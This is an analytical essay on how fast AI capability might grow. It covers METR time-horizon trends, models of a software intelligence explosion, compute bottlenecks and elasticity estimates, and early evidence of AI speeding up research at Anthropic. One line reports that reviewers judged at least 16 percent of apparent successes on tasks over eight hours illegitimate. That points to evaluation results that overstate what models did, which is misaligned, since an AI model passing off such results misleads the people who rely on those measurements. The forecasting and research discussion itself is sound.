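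Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings needed to reach them fall after the slowdown. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are longer still, and AI that completes week-long tasks half the time would come seven years late instead of two. Allowing for growth in human research staff changes little, since halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45 percent.

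Horizons have since grown faster than the old trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* notes that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours early that year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's revised 2026 estimates, puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold on the old estimate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports a later METR fit in which the horizon has doubled every 129 days since 2023 (confidence interval 104 to 158 days), or grown about sevenfold a year.

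A separate test gives similar evidence. *WeirdML Time Horizons* finds that time horizons doubled every 4.8 months between June 2023 and February 2026, although it relies on a language model's estimates of how long the tasks would take people.

The longest time horizons are the least certain. METR's test has few very long tasks, and the human completion times for those tasks are often estimates rather than measurements. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of apparent successes illegitimate. As of October 2026, METR had no time horizon for several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

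This creates two problems for the forecast, although none of it tests the projected delay, which begins only around 2028. The first problem is timing. If a month means about 167 working hours, a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 must double 3.8 more times to reach a month. At 129 days per doubling, that takes until about the middle of 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The four-year delay for month-long tasks would then disappear, though later milestones could still be delayed.

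The other problem is with the link between compute and capability. From 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. If that relationship held, research compute would have to grow about sevenfold a year for time horizons to do the same. OpenAI's total compute grew much more slowly than that in 2025, and the world's chip supply has grown more slowly since 2024 than it did in 2023.

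So horizons sped up without hardware growth speeding up to match. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the outcomes of its own attempts, makes up a sizable fraction of compute spending. If that is right, developers got a temporary boost by shifting compute to a method they had been underusing. Either way, a proportional rule fitted to the years before 2025 missed a large change in the growth rate within months.

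### Smooth growth can still be fast

Even if all the steps hold and capability follows supply, capability could still grow faster than in Shulman and Sandberg's gentle scenario, which assumed something like Moore's law. If computing power doubles every two years, it takes ten years to grow 32-fold. At the recent growth rate of AI chip supply, about 2.5-fold a year, it takes less than four years.

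*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Even without any discontinuity, Davidson gives a 15 percent chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year. One reason is that the gap may be much smaller than 10,000-fold. Humans have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzees, and making a model three times larger takes roughly ten times the training compute. If a tenfold increase in compute were enough, takeoff would be short at almost any plausible growth rate.

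The calculation below assumes that algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, and changes only the growth of training compute:

| Growth of training compute per year | Growth of effective compute | Years to cross a 10-fold gap | Years to cross a 10,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× (the trend since 2020) | 15× | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| 2.5× (recent supply growth) | 7.5× | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| 1.5× (a marked slowdown) | 4.5× | 1.5 | 6.1 |

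If training runs grow only as fast as supply has recently grown, the longer crossing takes about fourteen months more and the shorter one about three months more. *Takeoff speeds report* lists benefits of a slower takeoff: more clear warnings of danger before it is too late to act, more safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and more time for progress to spread beyond a single developer. But all of this would still have to happen within a few years.

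The table also shows that software becomes more important when hardware is limited. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms supply 41 percent of the growth in effective compute in the top row, 55 percent in the middle row and 73 percent in the bottom row. Davidson agreed with a reader of his work that longer hardware delays would raise the relative importance of software. The argument for a smooth takeoff therefore depends more on steady algorithmic progress as chips get scarcer, and limits on chip supply don't guarantee that progress will be steady.

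### Thresholds

Steady inputs can also carry a system past a point where its behaviour changes. Yudkowsky's example, in his reply to Christiano, is a nuclear pile. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, the reaction dies away, and after 10,000 generations less than a twenty-thousandth of the original number remains. If the operators raise that factor by about 0.2 percent, to 1.001, the reaction grows instead, and after 10,000 generations there are about 22,000 times as many neutrons as at the start.

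Full automation of AI research could be a threshold of this kind. If AI does some fraction of the research work in negligible time while people do the rest at their usual pace, research goes twice as fast at 50 percent automation, five times as fast at 80 percent, ten times at 90 and a hundred times at 99. At 100 percent, human labour no longer limits the speed. If AI took over another ten percentage points of the work each year, going from 80 to 90 percent would only double the speed of research, and the next year would remove the human limit.

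A defender of the smoothing view can answer that there would be warning before such a threshold, because research would already be going ten times as fast at 90 percent automation and everyone involved would notice. Davidson similarly argues that partial automation speeds up research and attracts investment, so the last tasks should be automated soon after the others. He put the chance of a substantial discontinuity around the human range, meaning a sudden jump equal to more than ten years of earlier progress, at about 6 percent. But even with plenty of warning, progress would not be smooth over calendar time if it accelerated steeply enough.

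The better reply is that researchers need chips as well as ideas. If the speed of research depends on how many experiments the available hardware can run, replacing every human researcher with a faster AI may change little. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to self-sustaining software progress on fixed hardware. Whitfill and colleagues build it into their model, where experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms, so automating research has no effect. They say that this assumption is contestable and that their forecast holds only until a software-only acceleration begins, if one ever does.

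## The view that software alone can speed up abruptly

A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI improves AI software with no growth in chips or in the number of human researchers. People who expect one can accept nearly all of the smoothing view's claims about hardware. They disagree with it about algorithmic efficiency, A, which a shortage of chips and power does not directly limit.

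The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. He reasoned that since designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that outdid people at all such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that recent models often leave intelligence out because it is hard to measure. They start from AI that already matches human researchers and describe what happens as it gets cheaper to run. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors smarter.

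### From better software to more researchers

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do research add to the research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. Hardware has a similar loop, since better chips run better chip-design tools, but a new chip design takes years to reach data centres in large numbers. A developer can put an improved model to work on research almost at once.

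The number of AI researchers that a developer can run is:

N = A × K / c

K is the compute set aside for running the copies, in operations per second, and c is the compute one copy needs with the starting software. A is again efficiency relative to the start, this time in running a model.

Suppose a developer has 2 million H100-equivalents, roughly OpenAI's position at the end of 2025, and uses a quarter of them to run AI researchers at 40 percent of peak speed. K, the compute available to those researchers, is then 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second. If c, the compute each researcher needs, is 10¹⁵ operations per second, Davidson's median figure for the human brain, the developer can run 200,000 of them. Leading AI companies employ a few thousand human researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers if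 AI researchers need about as much compute to run as today's systems. The number depends heavily on c, which nobody knows for an AI that can do the whole job.

The chips already installed when AI becomes able to do the research determine the size of the first AI workforce. If A then rises tenfold, the 200,000 AI researchers become 2 million without any new chips. Chip supply growing 2.5-fold a year would take two and a half years to produce the same increase.

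A later start also means a bigger first workforce, because three more years of growth at 2.5-fold a year would multiply the stock, and with it N, by about 16. Shulman and Sandberg's warning about late transitions therefore still applies in part, even if developers never leave a chip idle.

A large number of copies, N, may overstate the research workforce, because many copies of a mediocre researcher may not match one good researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

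### When each doubling comes faster than the last

More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because they find the easy improvements first. Most models of the loop use the same equation as Whitfill and colleagues, which goes back to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones, but with research labour R as the input instead of experimental compute:

dA/dt = k × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here k is a constant, and β again measures how much harder improvements become to find. The exponent λ now measures how much extra labour helps. It is at most 1, and lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work.

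Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R is proportional to N, and so to A. Putting A in place of R and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software:

(dA/dt) / A ∝ A^(λ−β)

If the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If r equals 1, progress continues at a steady exponential pace, and if r is below 1, it slows.

Researchers can try to measure r from historical data, since it is also the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If a field doubled its cumulative research effort and its software became four times as efficient, r was 2.

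Each doubling of A takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. When λ = 1, the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. If r is 2, the work grows 1.41-fold, so the next doubling takes 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.7, the work grows 2.69-fold, and the next doubling takes 1.35 times as long.

These differences compound. The table assumes that λ = 1 and that the first doubling takes three months:

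| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 3.6 years | 13 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1 month | 19 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 4 days | 10 months |

In the bottom row, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them would fit into about ten months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes this literally. An equation can describe a process well over many orders of magnitude and then fail near a limit, as exponential growth does for a population running out of food. He also shows that the infinity depends on the assumed form of the equation. If the growth rate rose with the logarithm of A instead of a power of A, software would still grow faster than any exponential but would never reach infinity. The outcome also depends on how long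 each trip round the loop takes, including any retraining.

Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at recent estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation.

### Estimates of how fast and how far

In a March 2025 paper, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used empirical evidence to argue that the returns to software research could be high enough for progress to accelerate after full automation. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden simulated what would follow.

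Their simulation starts when an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in research labour. Compute stays constant from then on. The model runs many times with different values for four parameters, drawn from these ranges:

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
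| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the software ceiling, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of research speed per doubling of parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is far below 900-fold because researchers also need compute for experiments, and the simulation holds that compute fixed. Davidson and Houlden give labour and experiments equal weight. On their median assumptions, having 30 times as many researchers makes software progress 2.8 times as fast, and having each of them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for a total of about 15. They also considered a survey of five AI researchers, whose answers implied a speed-up of about 10 or 28, depending on how the interviewer phrased the question. They chose a median of 8 to be cautious.

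Their estimate of r starts from a measured value of about 1.4 for image-recognition software. They double it because better training methods make models smarter as well as cheaper, then raise it to about 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They cut it to 3 because experimental compute no longer grows, and to 1.7 because researchers can no longer find easy gains at each new scale of hardware. Finally, they cut it to 1.2 to allow for returns that worsen as software matures.

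Only the first of these numbers measures returns directly, and it doesn't come from language models. The later steps rest partly on judgement, and they raise the estimate almost threefold and then bring it back down. Forethought acknowledges massive uncertainty and gives r a log-uniform distribution from a third of the median to three times the median. Under that distribution, r has about a 58 percent chance of being above 1, which accounts for the paper's estimate of a roughly 60 percent chance that progress accelerates at first.

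The simulations give these results:

| Progress achieved | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| More than 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

A "year's worth" means a year of AI progress at the recent pace, from hardware and software together. The model assumes that software supplied half of it, so three years' worth from software alone requires six years of software progress at that pace.

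The 60 percent result depends less on r than one might expect. At the median speed-up of 8, research that never accelerated further would produce eight years of software progress in a year, or four years of overall progress. The median acceleration is also gentle, since with r at 1.2 and labour at its median effect, each doubling takes only 3 percent less time than the last. In most of these runs, then, the initial jump in research labour accounts for much of the progress, and r only has to be high enough to keep progress from slowing too soon. Compressing ten years into one is harder because it requires returns to research that stay high and a distant ceiling on software progress.

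Six years separated GPT-2, a 2019 model that wrote passable paragraphs, from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, with ChatGPT halfway between them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates that another six years of such progress, a millionfold rise in effective compute, might mean 1,000 times as many copies, each significantly more capable and thinking four times as fast. At that rate, 30,000 expert-level AIs running at 30 times human speed would become 30 million running at 120 times human speed.

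Greenblatt has also estimated the chance of a takeoff driven by software alone, at first putting it at roughly 50 percent. He counted only a takeoff that raises effective compute more than 500-fold above trend, or about five years of algorithmic progress. He based the estimate directly on language models, whose algorithms had been improving three- to fourfold a year while hardware grew fourfold and research labour, adjusted for quality and for the losses in larger teams, grew 1.6-fold. He guessed that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times slower, which gives compute a weight of 0.4 in research (log₁₀ 2.5) and labour a weight of 0.6.

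A reader corrected an error in his first calculation from these figures. Total research input grew 4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6, or about 2.3-fold a year. If algorithms improved 3.5-fold, they doubled 1.5 times for each doubling of total input. With a fixed stock of chips, only labour grows, so the relevant figure is 0.6 × 1.5, or 0.9, which is slightly too low for acceleration. If algorithms improved fourfold, the figure is 0.99.

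Davidson replied that this left out a large effect. If each doubling of algorithmic efficiency yields about two doublings of useful research labour, because the models also get smarter, the estimate rises from 0.9 to 1.8. He also listed reasons to lower it, including the loss of new hardware scales to explore. Greenblatt then raised his probability to about 60 percent. His estimate and Davidson's lean the same way, but they share several assumptions, and modest changes to a few guessed numbers can reverse either conclusion.

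AI researchers as a group have been more doubtful. In a survey that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites, the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance of explosive growth within two years of the arrival of AI that outperforms people at every task.

### How much room software has left

Software can't improve forever, since no program will make a pocket calculator think like an expert. If the limit is close, the acceleration would end almost at once even if r started above 1. The economist Ege Erdil and his co-author Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a tenfold gain would equal about one year of progress at that rate.

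Davidson and Houlden answer by comparing AI training to human learning. Learning from birth to adulthood takes a human brain roughly 10²⁴ operations. If the first AI that can automate AI research takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train, its training is 10,000 times less efficient than human learning, and the brain proves that greater efficiency is possible. Allowing for uncertainty in both figures, they put this gap at 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

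Davidson and Houlden think that software could also become much more efficient than the brain. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in only about 10⁹ data points in 30 years, at one per second. Under the best-known rule for training language models, a model should get about 20 data points for every parameter. By that standard, people learn from far too little data for the size of their brains, because they don't live long enough to gather more. Human experts also spend most of their lives on things unrelated to their field, and neurons send signals slowly. Davidson and Houlden estimate that these limitations leave room for another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude of improvement beyond the brain, for a total of 6 to 16.

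The upper part of that range is mostly guesswork. It multiplies many rough factors together, and the estimate takes four orders of magnitude off the top partly because some gains may have been counted twice. There is little historical support for gains this large. In the best-documented case, the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell a hundredfold over three years. Still, compressing three years of progress into one needs only three orders of magnitude, and the comparison with the brain could supply those without the more speculative factors. It would fall short if the first automated researcher took only 10²⁶ FLOP to train, because the gap to the brain would then be only two orders of magnitude.

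A ceiling also slows progress well before software reaches it. In the simulation, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the ceiling, so a run that starts at the median of 1.2 drops below 1 after about a sixth of the distance, or less than two years' worth of progress. Greenblatt expects returns to stay high for longer and then fall more steeply near the ceiling, which would make progress faster in the middle.

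### A loop that starts gradually

The simulation begins on the day a company deploys a complete automated workforce, but real companies automate gradually. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code approved at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. By the time AI can do all the work, weaker systems will already have found many of the easy improvements, so the final step to full automation should add less than the simulation suggests.

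Davidson and Houlden ran a second version of the model to address this. In it, AI gradually speeds up research on the way to full automation, using up some of the easy gains. They again concluded that more than three years of progress in one year is likely, but more than ten is not.

If the loop starts gradually, its first effects should be visible already. In autumn 2026 METR spent 11 weeks looking for them at Anthropic, with access to internal performance data, compute and staffing figures, and about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered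 more in late 2025.

The estimate is fragile, ranging from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how the benchmarks are analysed and dropping to 1.4-fold when other companies' models are included. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check the attribution to AI, which matters most for the loop.

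If the estimate is right, AI is multiplying research labour by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure. Capability depends on hardware as well as software, so doubling the overall pace without faster hardware growth requires software to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share. If labour and experiments matter equally, research labour must rise by the square of that factor, which is 4- to 9-fold. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to about 10-fold. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12-fold.

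A tenfold boost to labour that only doubles the pace of progress falls far short of compressing years into months. The boost must also keep growing to maintain that pace, because each improvement takes more work than the last. Better models will enlarge it fast enough if and only if r is above 1.

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published a large revision to its forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) interprets METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI (80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, or 2^0.8). Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent even in the group's most aggressive model.

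All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, that a company forced to choose between its AI and a team of the world's best human researchers would keep the AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

They reached the 2027 date in several ways. A straight-line extension of the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's automation figures gives late 2027, and extending its staff's reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match a current speed-up of 1.7 times, gives a median of February 2027.

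These methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because most draw on evidence from one company. The forecasters published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors, and could not establish why their earlier model had been so far off. Most of the methods forecast when AI will be able to take over the research. That date could be right even if r is below 1 and progress slows again after an initial burst.

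Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner and moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards. Research labour at Anthropic grew much more than he would have expected from the improvement in its models, which strengthens the first half of the loop, where better models lead to more research labour. He is less sure how much extra labour can achieve on a fixed stock of chips. A doubled pace of progress without faster compute growth counts against the extreme view that more labour barely helps. But it doesn't test the milder view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that a shortage of compute for experiments would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. He is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project and thinks it "could still go either way".

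## The view that scarce compute slows software research too

Researchers rarely know in advance whether a change to a network's design or training data will help, so they train models with and without it and compare the results. These tests require chips. If the stock of chips is fixed, so is the amount of testing, and extra AI researchers may soon have no chips left to test their ideas on.

The developer in the previous section runs 200,000 AI researchers on a quarter of its 2 million H100-equivalents. If it used another quarter for experiments, again at 40 percent of peak speed, a trial with 1 percent of Grok 4's training compute would occupy all the experiment chips for about seven hours. The developer could run about 1,260 such trials a year, or one per AI researcher every 160 years. If the trials were a thousand times smaller, each researcher could run about six a year. The speed of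 software research therefore depends heavily on how much researchers can learn from small trials.

Small trials can give misleading results. Anson Ho of Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas can fail in small trials but help larger models. Ho thinks that training on human feedback and training for step-by-step reasoning would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, yet both became very important for larger ones. A developer that could run only small trials might have dropped them.

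AI researchers could make up for scarce compute for a while by choosing their experiments more carefully and stopping failing ones early. But Forethought adds, in its account of the objection, that ideas get harder to find. Once researchers are getting all they can from each experiment, they need to run more experiments every year to keep up the same pace.

### A ceiling on the pace of research

Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with a constant-elasticity formula. For AI research it is:

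P = [αX^ρ + (1 − α)R^ρ]^(1/ρ)

P is the pace of research, X is experimental compute and R is research labour. All three equal 1 at the start. The weight α sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and ρ determines how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so σ is below 1 when ρ is negative.

If ρ is negative, R^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour R grows. This leaves only the compute term, so P approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ) × X. With equal weights (α = 0.5) and fixed compute, the ceiling is 32X for ρ = −0.2 and 2X for ρ = −1. If ρ is zero, the formula becomes X^α × R^(1−α), which has no ceiling as labour grows.

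The table gives the pace of research for different amounts of labour, with equal weights and no extra compute:

| ρ | Elasticity (σ) | 10× labour | 1,000× labour | 100,000× labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2× | 32× | 316× | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0× | 18× | 66× | 1,024× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 20× | 32× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.5× | 5.7× |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |

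Epoch AI has used this model to argue against a software intelligence explosion. Epoch used an elasticity of 0.7, which the economists Oberfield and Raval had estimated for US manufacturing and which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note on the objection, says economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, those values put the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

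Software progress would slow after research reached its ceiling, because ideas keep getting harder to find. If P replaces research labour in the previous section's equation for software progress, then once P stops rising, the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(−β), so each improvement slows the next. The growth rate returns to its starting value when A has risen to P^r. With r = 1.2, that happens after a 64-fold gain in efficiency if the ceiling is 32, an 8-fold gain if it is 5.7, and a 2.3-fold gain if it is 2.

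Efficiency can still rise suddenly under a ceiling. Suppose efficiency had been tripling every year, unlimited labour becomes available overnight, and researchers working in parallel never duplicate each other's work. With a ceiling of 32, the first tenfold gain takes ten weeks instead of 2.1 years, and the full 64-fold gain takes about 13 months instead of nearly four years. With a ceiling of 2, efficiency rises 2.3-fold in six and a half months instead of nine, which few people would call an explosion. So it matters a great deal whether ρ is nearer to −0.2 or −1.

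### What AI companies' spending implies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from prices. If compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily use one in place of the other will buy a lot more compute per researcher, while a company that needs both in fixed proportions will hardly change the ratio. They therefore plotted compute per employee against the ratio of wages to compute prices, both on logarithmic scales, allowed for permanent differences between companies, and took the slope of the line as the elasticity.

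With raw compute as the input, they found an elasticity of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). An elasticity above 1 means extra labour can make up for a fixed amount of compute without limit.

They then tried a different input, the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. This number is x × X/T, where T is training compute and x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If experiments a thousand times smaller than the full training run are good enough, x is 1,000. With this input, the estimated elasticity was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

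The same purchases can suggest either that compute and labour are easy substitutes or that they are poor ones, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose wages stay constant, the price of compute falls tenfold, and companies respond by using 400 times as much research compute per researcher. Such a large response makes compute and labour look like easy substitutes. But suppose the largest training run has also grown 400-fold. An experiment at 1 percent of its size now needs 400 times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 40 times as much. Companies still run as many of these experiments per researcher as before, despite the higher price, so labour is presumably a poor substitute for them.

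Which of the two versions is right affects whether software progress can feed on itself. Whitfill and Wu show that with an elasticity above 1, growth is explosive under the usual condition that r is above 1. With an elasticity below 1, research effort hits its ceiling, and growth explodes only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. In that case, a fixed staff of human researchers alone could set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

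If the elasticity is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but the feedback is still weaker because only labour's share of the research counts. Ho and Whitfill (2025) put that share at about a third in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. On that assumption, r would have to exceed 3 rather than 1.

Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The elasticity would be the same if the true ratio was different but constant, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed over time. The near-frontier estimate is especially sensitive to this assumption, because a constant ratio means that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. *The Economics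 of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used much more compute on experiments than on final training runs in 2024.

The other data have gaps too. The headcounts include sales and operations staff. Wages come from company accounts where those exist, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. For some years, Whitfill and Wu also had to guess which chips each company was using.

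They reran the analysis in several ways, and the near-frontier elasticity stayed close to zero or below it. The raw-compute elasticity changed more, falling to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards. That estimate has a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. When they calculated the price of compute differently, the elasticity fell to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the drop to 0.89 crosses the important threshold of 1.

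One reason to prefer the near-frontier version is that adding the size of training runs to the analysis completely changed the elasticity, which shouldn't happen if raw compute is the right input. But the raw-compute version uses better data. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Scarce compute could also slow software progress because some new methods help less at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues found in experiments that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with scale, and they used these results to estimate where efficiency gains had come from. At about 10²² FLOP, a typical compute level for notable models in 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and data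 contributed 3.7, and all the other changes together contributed 2.6. At 10¹⁶ FLOP the total gain might be only about 20-fold, which is less than hardware following Moore's law would have improved over a decade.

They also show that growth in compute can be mistaken for a stream of inventions. A developer could invent nothing new and train one design, a transformer with a modern refinement called mixture of experts, on more compute every year. The design's efficiency advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63 percent a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer would stay at a factor of two.

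In this example, training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate for notable models. If the advantage over the LSTM is a power of compute, as the fitted curves imply, then compute growth of 2.5-fold a year would cut the 63 percent gain to about 37 percent, and 1.5-fold growth would cut it to 15 percent. If compute stopped growing, the gain would stop too, and extra researchers could not restore it because it comes from the growth in compute.

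In his Epoch AI essay, Ho applies this to the debate over a software intelligence explosion. As far as he knows, no existing model of the explosion includes larger training runs as a source of software progress. Modelers credit researchers with gains that partly came from scale, so they may heavily overstate what more researchers could achieve.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes the system ten times as capable. Raising A from 100 to 10,000 does nothing, because the training run is too small to use the better algorithms. At that point, even a brilliant automated research team could not raise capability further until more chips arrived.

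But they also suggest that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because those developers expected to scale up. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have good reason to look for methods that get more out of it, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Past progress would then be a poor guide to what AI researchers could do under a shortage.

The experiments leave plenty of room for doubt. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute and did not test improvements in training data, which Ho thinks may account for most software progress. In one early case, researchers trained a small language model to imitate a larger one and kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with about 3 percent of its training compute. Ho notes that models improved over the year before his February 2026 essay without much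 growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

A fixed stock of chips can also still be large. If researchers discovered a successor to the transformer, a developer with 2 million H100-equivalents could use it at that scale immediately and gain whatever advantage it has there. The scale evidence is therefore a good reason to expect less from existing methods, but a weaker reason to expect less from new ones. Gundlach and colleagues add, however, that new methods may look unremarkable, or even worse than the old ones, until someone tests them with enough compute.

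### Davidson's replies

Davidson's note takes the objection seriously but concludes that compute probably won't hold back a software intelligence explosion until its late stages.

Davidson puts little weight on elasticities from other industries. Economists usually estimate them where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply AI labour by thousands or more. They also tend to find easier substitution over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around whichever input is plentiful. Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks.

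The manufacturing studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. That exceeds the 5.7-fold limit that the manufacturing elasticity implies for unlimited labour of any quality. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are even roughly right, the manufacturing elasticity can't be right for AI research.

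Forethought's note also lists ways to get more from the same chips. Researchers could run smaller trials, choose better ideas to test, design the tests better, abandon failures sooner and make every part of the training code more efficient. Some of these have no real equivalent in a washing-machine factory. Since AI can improve by several routes, including better data and better tools around a finished model, Davidson argues that a shortage of compute would have to block all of them to stop progress.

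His most important reply is that researchers need experiments, and software progress reduces the compute each experiment takes. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many trials of models at a given level of capability. Both inputs to research then grow together, and the ceiling disappears whatever the value of ρ. This works only if trials at a fixed level of capability remain useful. If researchers must test ideas with nearly as much compute as the largest run, better algorithms don't help, because the same chips still allow the same number of tests.

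Chan and 21 co-authors, including Davidson, reach a similar conclusion in their September 2026 review. The limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if the compute needed for experiments rises in proportion to the size of the largest training runs. It is unclear whether it does, because researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs and may get better at it.

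Davidson also thinks the ceilings are unrealistically low. He finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up software progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would do so less than 30-fold. He therefore estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. But the two sides disagree about the ceiling itself, so a sceptic can accept a low one, as Davidson acknowledges.

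He says a ρ in that range would make little difference until AI labour had grown about 100,000-fold, but the formula suggests it would matter sooner. With 1,000 times the labour, research would run 32 times as fast at ρ = 0 but only 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2.

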